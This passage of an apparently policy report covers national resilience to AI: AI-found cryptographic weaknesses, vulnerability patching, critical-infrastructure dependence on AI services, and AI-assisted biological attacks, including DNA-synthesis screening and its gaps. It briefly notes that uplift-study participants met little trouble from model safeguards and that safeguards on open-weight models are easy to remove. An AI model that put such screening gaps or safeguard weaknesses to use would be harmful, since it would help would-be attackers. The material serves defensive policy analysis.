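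Researchers at the two companies found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They told the US government, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said that the public faced no immediate threat, which Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read as a strong sign that no general collapse was coming. Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026).

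Replacements already exist. Cryptographers have long expected large quantum computers to break several common cryptographic methods. In 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, published its first post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and do not share the newly found weaknesses. On 2 December, the US government called for a faster move to these standards. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner. Both had been planning to finish several years from now (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*).

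Two rich software companies expected to need years, so a whole country will need at least as long. Each organisation must first find out where it uses the old methods, which may be in payment terminals, identity cards, industrial controllers or products from suppliers that have closed. Both ends of a connection need to support the new method, so a bank cannot drop the old one while some of its customers' devices still depend on it. Keys and signatures also tend to be larger under the new standards, and some small devices lack the memory for them. Switching does not protect messages that spies have already copied in the hope of reading them later, so governments should start with information that must stay secret for decades.

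Keeping the weaknesses secret gives countries time to switch to new standards, but nobody knows how much. The companies said in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and Chan estimates that China's best models are not far behind. Somebody else could well find the same weaknesses before most countries have finished switching. AI could also find faults in the new standards one day. Engineers can prepare now by building systems whose algorithms can be replaced without new hardware.

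### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search code that outsiders cannot see, and they can scan a program before releasing it. A flaw they remove stays removed, so a stable program should become harder to attack as models improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI presented PHP2Shell as a success for defenders, in which frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did.

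Attackers may benefit too. In the same case, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported one underlying fault within two weeks, after it had gone largely unexploited for more than a decade. Calif was working under an OpenAI programme, so the discoveries were not fully independent, but they suggest that once good tools are available, several groups may find the same flaw at nearly the same time. Some of those groups will be criminals or spies. They can also run cheap searches like Britain's £13,000 exercise, and they can skip most of the checking because a false lead wastes only some of their time.

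The NCSC has warned of an "increased risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker", as Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* reported. This is probably right for organisations that patch slowly, but wrong for some that patch fast. A browser maker can scan its code with the best models and update most of its users' computers within days. A clinic with ten-year-old equipment gains little from better scanning because it cannot change the code and may have no patch to install, while AI makes its attackers more capable. The national balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends heavily on how many organisations resemble the clinic, which governments can change.

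### What governments can do

Paying the maintainers of shared software is one of the cheaper options. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles security reports for PHP's core. Between the start of July and mid-October, the group published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Funding AI scanning alone would add to that workload. The German-funded audit in 2024 led a developer to the fault, but the team lacked the people and the decision process to finish the job, so public grants should also cover checking, repair and testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that the PHP Foundation wants companies that run on PHP to contribute. Many will leave it to others, for the same reason that resilience in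 general is underfunded.

Governments can also set deadlines for installing patches. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA began giving federal agencies deadlines to fix flaws that attackers were already using. Deadlines work best where staff can meet them. A hospital that rushes a patch may disable its own equipment, and a deadline can't help if a product has no patch because its maker no longer supports it. Rules for essential services could allow an exception if the operator disconnects the unsupported machine or puts it on a separate network.

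Liability puts pressure on software companies, which can usually prevent flaws more easily than their customers can. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and can make its manufacturer pay when a defect harms someone, including one that a missing security update would have fixed. It exempts free software that people develop outside a business. Without that exemption, volunteers might stop maintaining code that thousands of companies use. Liability acts slowly, since a victim must first show that a particular flaw caused the damage.

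Secure-by-design rules apply before anyone suffers harm, requiring manufacturers to remove known flaws before sale, choose safe default settings and provide updates. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to supply security updates, normally for at least five years. It excludes medical devices, which have their own rules, and does little about equipment that people bought years ago.

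Practical help may do more for hospitals and small organisations than another duty. Britain's planned Cyber Shield is meant to use AI to find vulnerabilities in old public systems and coordinate their repair nationally, so that each council would not need to hire its own specialists. OpenAI's subsidised models and training could also help if recipients have staff with time to use them. *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities*, guidance from the government agency NCSC New Zealand, recommends ordinary security controls as organisations' best defence while AI keeps finding new flaws. It also recommends ways to detect and contain intruders. For example, a hospital that cannot patch its scanner can still keep it off the internet and separate from patient records.

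## How can essential services keep running when AI fails?

Even a hospital with fully patched software has to slow or stop work if an AI service it depends on goes offline. An attack could cause the outage, but so could a bad update, a power cut at a data centre or a supplier's bankruptcy.

### Where AI creates weak points

Utilities use AI to balance loads on the electricity grid and spot unusual behaviour, and transport operators use it to coordinate traffic, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. Water companies can use it to control pumps, hospitals to rank patients by urgency, and banks to block suspicious payments. These tools can improve routine service while making it more fragile when something goes wrong.

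Part of the problem is that many operators rely on the same few suppliers. Ten hospitals might buy ten different triage tools and still lose them all to a single fault if every tool relies on the same company's model, running on the same cloud provider's servers. Interruptions at data centres could set off cascading failures across other critical systems, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026).

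AI also removes slack. A scheduling tool that fills 97% of a hospital's beds instead of 85% lets the hospital treat more patients but leaves fewer empty beds when something goes wrong. Staff also get out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced the AI. The study compared two periods, so a heavier workload or some other change may explain part of the drop.

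Automated systems can also do damage before anyone understands the problem. In August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent millions of unintended share orders and lost the company about $440 million in 45 minutes. Mistakes by an AI agent that opens valves or redirects ambulances would be at least as hard to catch, and a person who has three seconds to approve each action cannot properly supervise it.

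AI may perform worst in emergencies. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI handles uncertainty well when statistics can describe it, but struggles with cascading failures that go beyond the assumptions in its training. They would limit what AI may decide alone and match the type of human oversight to the sector, which only works if the humans can still do the job.

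### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained in *Normal Accidents* (1984) why some systems are prone to disasters that nobody foresees. One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They also concluded from other instruments that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

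Perrow called a system interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. A system is tightly coupled if each step quickly follows the last in a fixed order, with little room to stop or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since staff can take a few days to fix a mistake in room bookings. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

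Extra safety devices may not prevent failures, because each device adds parts that can fail or interact with the rest. In 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A safeguard also contributed to an outage at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025. According to Amazon, the company ran three independent copies of a program that keeps an important database reachable, so that the failure of one copy would do no harm. One copy ran late and replaced the current list of addresses with an outdated one, just as another copy was deleting outdated lists. This made the database unreachable, and many websites and apps that depended on it failed.

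Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which ran dangerous, complex operations for years with very few serious accidents. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and could report their own mistakes without fear. In a crisis, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

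The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) using the record of the US nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental detonation. He found a worrying number of near misses and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. A good safety record can therefore owe a fair amount to luck. The Berkeley findings also transfer poorly to AI, because a carrier's crew practises for years with equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI supplier may replace its model overnight. Rehearsal is still worthwhile, but operators should also loosen the coupling, for example by keeping spare beds or by delaying an agent's riskier actions long enough for someone to cancel them.

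### Carnegie's case for acting early

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can make it safe. Grids and telephone networks increasingly need AI, which itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout might therefore disable an AI tool that engineers were counting on to restore power. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to take over when it fails.

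They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks, a problem they still struggle with. Their main recommendation, addressed to federal and state governments as well as companies, is to apply established resilience standards and practices to AI now, before operators build it in so deeply that changing course becomes too expensive. They think the investment boom can cover the cost. In a separate HSToday article, *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for a clearer picture of which AI infrastructure is critical, covering much more than the companies that build the models, and for operators to share information better.

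The argument about timing is convincing, because manual controls cost a water company much less if it asks for them when buying a system than if it adds them ten years later. Pendleton and colleagues are less convincing about banks. They suggest that an AI failure there might cause nothing worse than an unneeded fraud alert, but faulty trading software nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in under an hour.

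The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, reached a similar view in November in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The paper draws on discussions with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity, and makes 18 recommendations for putting operational resilience at the centre of American AI security policy. The group's members include companies that sell security for industrial equipment, which would profit from some of the recommendations.

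### Estonia's minimum viable state

A government can't back up every service, so it has to decide which ones to protect first. Estonia has thought about this longer than most countries. In 2007, during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of its government, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. Some of the targets blocked foreign traffic so that Estonians could still reach their sites.

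In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of Estonian identity cards, which people use to sign contracts and access public services online. The government suspended the digital certificates on about 750,000 cards. Services kept running because people had other ways to prove who they were.

*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes a doctrine of six policies based on this experience. Its authors include senior Estonian officials, bankers, an academic and two executives from Nortal, a company that builds software for governments. The justice ministry presents the paper as a contribution to debate, so the policies are not law.

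The first policy is to list the functions that a country cannot lose for even an hour, called the "minimum viable state". A function qualifies only if losing it would directly threaten, for example, life, public order or financial settlement within minutes or hours. Political importance alone does not qualify a function, and a service that can run acceptably in some reduced form belongs in a lower tier.

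| Tier | Examples | How long a failure is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Population registers, grid and water control, emergency lines, core payment systems | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Most of the health system, taxes and benefits, ports, large banks | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small firms, council back offices, consumer services | No fixed limit |

For each function in the top tier, the government would choose whether to run it in-house, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supplier with allies, or buy it commercially with the right to inspect and leave. It would keep a register of what each function depends on and what would replace each supplier. It would also rehearse every replacement on a public schedule, because an untested fallback can't be relied on. The number of functions in the top tier needs a legal cap, because every ministry has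 a reason to want its own services included, and a list that covers everything gives no guidance in a crisis.

The second policy is to give each service that establishes trust, such as digital identity, signatures and official registers, an alternative built on different technology, as the identity cards had. The third is to set minimum security standards and give a regulator the power, subject to quick court review, to suspend an unsafe system, much as an aviation authority can ground a fleet.

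Under the fourth, defenders would get legal authority in advance to act as fast as AI-assisted attackers, and their own AI could contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. This is hard to reconcile with Perrow's theory, since it adds fast automated parts to an already complex system. Raieste and colleagues recognise that a false alarm could cut off a hospital or freeze payments, so they restrict automatic action to low-consequence cases under rules set beforehand. An AI that misjudges the consequences could still do harm.

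The fifth policy would train the whole population, from schoolchildren to a volunteer cyber reserve, and share the rarest specialists with allies. The sixth would have officials disclose serious incidents within 24 hours through channels people already know. It would also put defensive powers under independent oversight.

Estonia is one of the best-prepared digital states in the world, but it has not yet met its own ambitions. It is moving public services to the cloud so that officials could run them from abroad during an occupation (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026, *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*). In November, the auditor general told parliament that by June only 13 of 122 critical information systems, about 11%, could operate from outside the country (Teige, 2026, *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips*).

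### A hospital network loses its AI provider

Imagine a network of five hospitals that handles 1,000 outpatient appointments a day. It buys two tools from one AI provider: a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and a scheduling tool that assigns appointments, beds and staff. One Monday morning, the provider has an outage that lasts three days.

Emergency triage belongs in the top tier under the Estonian test, and scheduling in the second. If the triage tool fails, nurses have to start ranking patients by hand within minutes, so they need to know at once. Sandle (2026) makes a similar point in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, which says that banks' AI must stay under control when the infrastructure around it breaks. A triage screen that freezes on an old ranking is more dangerous than a blank one, so the tool should go blank if its data are more than a few minutes old.

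As an invented example, suppose that when a scheduling system fails, staff who improvise can handle 40% of normal appointments. Staff with a paper plan they have never used handle 40% on the first day, 60% on the second and 70% on the third. Staff who have rehearsed the plan handle 70% from the start. A standby supplier needs four hours of a ten-hour day to take over, and then everything runs normally.

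| Preparation | Appointments postponed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | None before the outage |
| Paper plan, never rehearsed | 1,300 | A little staff time |
| Paper plan, rehearsed twice a year | 900 | 200 appointments a year lost to rehearsals |
| Rehearsed plan and standby supplier | 120 | The same 200 appointments, plus $600,000 a year |

Rehearsing saves 400 appointments per outage but uses up 200 a year, so on this measure it is worthwhile only if such outages happen at least once every two years. The case for rehearsing triage is much stronger, because a nurse who misses a stroke cannot correct the mistake a week later.

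The standby supplier saves another 780 appointments. If an outage happens once every two years, the supplier costs about $1,500 per appointment saved. The hospitals must also train staff on a second system and trust another company with patient data.

The second supplier is much less useful if it shares a weakness with the first. If each is down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each one's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, that rises to about nine and a half hours. Before paying for a standby, the network should ask both companies which model and data centres they use.

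When the provider's service returns, the network should restart its systems in stages. Staff first enter the paper records, since a scheduling tool working from Friday's data would assign beds that are already occupied. They then run the tool alongside the manual system at one hospital and compare the results before extending it to the others. If this takes a day at 85% of normal capacity, the network loses another 150 appointments. Restarting in stages also helps the provider, whose servers could fail again if every customer reconnected at once.

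### Do backups and rehearsals work?

The evidence comes mostly from individual outages, with no comparison case to show how much preparation helped, but some of it is still persuasive. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the engineers knew how to use them.

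Netflix regularly rehearses the loss of an entire Amazon cloud region by moving its traffic to another. By its own account, it had only a brief disruption when a real fault hit one of those regions in September 2015, while other Amazon customers had longer outages. Moving patients to another hospital is harder than moving video traffic to another region.

In 2017 the WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The National Audit Office, which checks public spending, found that the health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so at first it was unclear who was in charge. Installing security updates promptly would probably have helped more than any rehearsal, because the attack used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

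Duplicate facilities help little if they all rely on one connection. On 13 November 2026, a communication fault affected every US centre that guides aircraft between airports, as ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026) reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. Sources blamed a network update that caused a reboot and a crash, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). The FAA blamed a flood of data from two sites, according to Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Neither explanation involves AI, but a shared AI service could fail in a similar way.

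The FAA's safe fallback was to keep aircraft on the ground. This was expensive, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights while they recovered (PBS News, *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover*, 2026). Hospitals and water companies have no equivalent because they cannot shut down while a fault is fixed.

Manual fallback has the best evidence behind it, at least where staff stay in practice. A second supplier helps if it is independent of the first, which is hard to check from outside. Estonia's success with identity cards is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers warned the government about two months before it suspended the certificates, and a sudden failure would have been harder to handle.

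### Who pays?

About 80% of the owners and operators of US critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn’t Have to Break Things*. They bear only part of the cost when they fail, so they tend to spend too little on resilience. If the $600,000 standby supplier saved the hospital network only $350,000 a year, the network would not buy it without a grant or a legal duty, even if patients and neighbouring hospitals saved another $500,000.

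A grant spreads the cost across taxpayers, though some of the money will go to operators who would have paid anyway. Where a regulator sets prices, as it often does for electricity and water, it can let companies recover the cost through bills, which burden poorer households most. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their systems and plan how to leave important technology suppliers, and it lets European authorities supervise the most critical of those suppliers directly. Governments could also make AI providers pay more when their failures disrupt an essential service, since a refund of part of the monthly fee is far less than a hospital's losses. Providers would then raise their prices, and some might stop selling to hospitals.

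These duties should do little harm to a cautious country's competitive position. A water company won't lose customers to foreign rivals by keeping manual valves, and a local hospital will seldom lose patients to them by practising how to work on paper. Banks and ports are more exposed to foreign competition, so the case for common international standards is stronger for them.

As with patching, small operators need help more than new duties. A rural water company may have a handful of employees and no security specialist. The *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, an Institute for Security and Technology project on services that protect life, starts from the view that the best solutions will often have nothing to do with cybersecurity. For a small water company, that could mean a pump that can be started by hand and a tank that holds a day's supply, which gives a worker time to drive out and start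 the pump.

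## What protects a population against AI-assisted biological attacks?

A contagious disease keeps spreading until something slows it, whereas a water company whose software fails can run its pumps by hand until the software is restored. AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen (a disease-causing microbe) or help an expert make a worse one. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

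### How much does AI help?

Two studies from February 2026 reached very different results, probably because one took place on computers and the other in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on a range of difficult problems to solve on a computer. They were 4.16 times as accurate with access to several leading models as with the internet alone (the plausible range was 2.6 to 6.9). With the models, they also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests experts had taken. That comparison favoured the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

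*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices worked without human guidance on tasks that represent skills with both good and harmful uses. Seventy-seven of them could use frontier models with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

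So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than double the chance). The AI group tended to get further before failing, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

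The two results are compatible. AI can supply knowledge that once took years of study, but it helps less with handling living cells and noticing when something has gone wrong. Both studies used models from 2025, which developers have since replaced several times, so current models may help more than the laboratory result suggests. That result also provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

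### Screening orders for DNA

A biological design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it. Laboratories often buy DNA from companies that manufacture it to order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the main chokepoint for stopping misuse.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains how suppliers screen orders for synthetic nucleic acids. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. The supplier also checks who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible, since a university virologist may have a good reason to order a sequence when a stranger with a new email address does not.

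Screening can stop an unqualified buyer from obtaining recognisably dangerous material. It misses material from suppliers that do not screen, and it does nothing about organisms that people take from nature or alter by other means. It can also fail at companies that do screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a fictitious organisation placed orders that should have raised concern, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them.

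AI also makes screening harder, because it can design proteins that work like known ones but have different sequences. A 2025 *Science* study led by Microsoft researchers found gaps in the screening tools that suppliers use. After the toolmakers issued updates, the tools caught on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools...* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test of four updated tools, in which two performed robustly and further upgrades improved the others.

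Updates of this kind may not keep working. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that screeners should learn to predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins, instead of checking what it resembles. Google DeepMind has shown that it can add a hidden watermark to AI-designed proteins without damaging them, according to NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. A watermark helps only if the designer uses a tool that adds one, and an attacker could choose another tool.

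Screening is cheap compared with most biodefence. Suppliers can get the software free, so much of the cost is staff time for checking customers and reviewing flagged orders. A company could start screening within months, and the new American policy allows less than a year for the whole system.

### Who has to screen?

The White House issued that policy on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) and report flagged orders to the authorities. Earlier rules relied mainly on suppliers' own assurances, but now the standards institute NIST will test the screening services,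 according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

| | Who must screen | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers to federally funded life-science researchers | Researchers lose federal funding for up to five years | Issued November 2026, full force October 2027 |
| European Union | Everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
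| United Kingdom | Nobody, though guidance asks all suppliers to do so | None | Guidance published October 2024 |
| China | Nobody under national screening rules, though some large suppliers do so voluntarily | None | No national screening policy |

The British and Chinese entries come from Mehta and Hopkins, whose account of American policy stops in March 2026, so Britain or China may have acted since. The European rules are part of a much wider Biotech Act. Ministers were still arguing in June over the act's extension of drug monopolies, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

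The American policy does not cover privately funded buyers. About 25% of American human-pathogen research has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. The policy also leaves out benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and NIST may not get enough money to carry out its role, according to experts quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

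Congress could cover private buyers too. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would have the Commerce Department regulate the DNA synthesis industry, and the House has a similar bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in such rules, since controls on DNA may reduce pressure to control AI models, but the manufacturers were asking to be regulated themselves.

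### When one country screens and another does not

Only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide visibly screen their orders, according to Zakaria and colleagues. Suppliers that don't screen can offer lower prices and faster delivery, and may attract customers whom others would question. A country that makes only its own companies screen can therefore lose business to foreign suppliers while its population remains exposed to what they sell.

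Rules on buyers or market access work better, because foreign suppliers gain no advantage in a country where every seller must screen. American buyers purchase 30% to 40% of the synthetic DNA sold worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. A small cautious state has much less leverage unless it acts with others. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that free screening software could also win over governments that hesitate to put their own companies at a disadvantage.

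Screening orders helps even before every supplier does it. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those do it accurately. A buyer who picks a supplier at random then has a 72% chance of being stopped, but one who knows which companies don't screen can simply order from them. This is why Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want bad actors to remain unsure which suppliers would let an order through. The public list of approved suppliers that American researchers will need makes that uncertainty harder to maintain.

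### Detecting an outbreak early

If a pathogen gets out, detection limits the damage only by letting people act sooner. In an outbreak that doubles every four days, a warning two weeks earlier means about one-eleventh as many infections when the response begins.

Sewage can reveal an infection before anyone sees a doctor. In 2022, British scientists found related polioviruses in London sewage samples dating back to February. The authorities announced this in June and, from August, offered a booster to every child in the city aged one to nine. London had no known case of paralysis, so hospitals alone would probably have missed the spread. But the vaccinations came about six months after the first samples.

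Most sewage tests look for particular pathogens, so they would miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. It is expensive because a rare virus makes up a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage. It also misses people whose homes have no sewer connection and pathogens that leave little trace in human waste.

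The same sequencing method works on samples from patients, which contain much more of the pathogen than sewage does. St Thomas' Hospital in London has used it to identify the cause of severe lung infections within a day. But hospital sequencing can detect a pathogen only after somebody falls ill, reaches a hospital that has the equipment and gets the test, so it and sewage sequencing complement each other.

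The United States began building its national sewage monitoring system in September 2020 and had many sites running within two years. By 2025 the system cost about $125 million a year, or roughly 37 cents per American, and the government proposed cutting that to $25 million. Routine nationwide metagenomic sequencing would cost more and probably take several years to set up.

### Masks and cleaner air

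Masks and clean air can slow an airborne disease before anyone has identified it. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, filters at least 95% of test particles, but it protects much less if it fits badly or the wearer takes it off to eat. Reusable rubber respirators last for years. Assuming each one costs $40, a country could buy them for five million health, power, water and food workers for $200 million, not counting storage and spare filters.

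Governments need to buy respirators in advance. In March 2020, American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe year-long pandemic. Buying and distributing enough respirators might take a year or two in normal times, but in an emergency every country wants the same factories' output.

Cleaner air protects people even if they do nothing. In the standard Wells–Riley model, a person's chance of infection in a room is 1 − e^(−k/Q), where Q is the flow of clean air and k depends on how much virus infected people breathe out and how long everyone shares the room. If a pupil has a 20% chance of infection in a stuffy classroom, tripling the flow of clean air cuts it to about 7%. The model assumes evenly mixed air, so it overstates the benefit for someone sitting next to the infected person.

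Real-world evidence on cleaning indoor air is mixed. In a study of more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, pupils in rooms with mechanical ventilation had about a 74% lower risk of COVID-19 than those in rooms without it, although the schools may have differed in other ways. A small randomised trial of air purifiers in Australian care homes, published in 2024, found no clear overall reduction in respiratory infections, although residents also mixed outside the rooms with purifiers. Far-ultraviolet lamps, which kill airborne microbes with light that barely penetrates skin, cut airborne bacteria by 98% in a room-sized test chamber. There is much less evidence from occupied buildings, where the lamps can also produce some ozone.

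A portable air purifier costs a few hundred dollars and works the day it arrives. Rebuilding ventilation can cost thousands of dollars a room, and doing it across a country would take a decade or more, with most of the work happening when owners renovate.

Measures that are each too weak to stop an outbreak can stop it together. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each infected person would otherwise infect three others. Masks that halve transmission would lower that number to 1.5, and the outbreak would still grow. Adding cleaner air that cuts the remaining transmission by 40% would lower it to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink. Neither measure would do much against a disease that spread through food or insects.

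### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines can protect people for months or years, but they arrive late. Moderna first gave its COVID-19 vaccine to a volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, 326 days after the genome's publication. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, so using AI to design vaccines faster saves little time unless those steps also get faster.

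Watson and colleagues, of Imperial College London, estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million if the count includes deaths that countries did not attribute to the disease. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of a new threat being identified. That would take years of work on prototype vaccines, trial networks and factories that stay open between emergencies. The United States spent more than $10 billion on its COVID-19 programme, but in August 2025 its health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to redesign.

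It may not be possible to develop an effective vaccine. Researchers have sought one against HIV for four decades without success. Treatments can partly compensate for the lack of a vaccine, but they also take time to develop. Paxlovid, an effective pill for COVID-19, reached patients only at the end of 2021.

### Defences that work against any pathogen

Governments do not know which pathogen an attacker would choose, and AI may widen the choice. Suppose $1 billion buys either a vaccine stockpile against one of 20 equally likely pathogens or respirators that halve the spread of any airborne one. The vaccine might be far better if officials guess the pathogen correctly, but their chance of that is only 5%.

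Respirators and clean air also help against influenza, so spending on them is useful even if no attack comes. They also don't require scientists to study particular dangerous pathogens, and such research creates risks of its own. An attacker who expects a prepared population to contain the outbreak may be deterred from trying (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience*, 2026). This deterrence works poorly on people who would be satisfied with a small attack.

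AI can also improve these defences. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's uses in biological defence deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. Faster analysis of sewage samples is a plausible early gain, because it needs no clinical trial.

### Is attack cheaper than defence?

Biological attacks cost far less to carry out than to defend against. Attackers can choose the time and place, and a contagious pathogen spreads without further effort from them, while defenders must protect millions of people for years. Even an attack with anthrax, which does not spread from person to person, can cost far more to clean up than to carry out. The anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001 killed five people, and decontaminating the buildings cost an estimated $320 million.

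The biologist Kevin Esvelt argued in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that the number of people able to start a pandemic will grow as biotechnology spreads. He recommends strong physical defences but also wants to delay access to dangerous capabilities, because those defences take time to build. On this view, safeguards in AI models, even imperfect ones, remain necessary, as do limits on who can use the most capable biological tools.

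Biological attacks have been harder to carry out than this reasoning suggests. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its biological attacks killed nobody, and it turned to a chemical weapon. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial also suggest that practical skill is a barrier. But AI developers are working to lower that barrier, and laboratories are automating more of the manual work, so past failures are becoming a weaker guide to future risk.

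The case for restrictions is strongest now, while most buildings have poor ventilation and vaccines take months. A developer can add a safeguard to a closed model in weeks, and suppliers can begin screening within a year. Neither would stop every attacker, and safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Still, a few years' delay would give governments enough time to buy respirators and expand sewage monitoring, provided they spent the money then.

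## How can elections, payments and jobs withstand AI-driven disruption?

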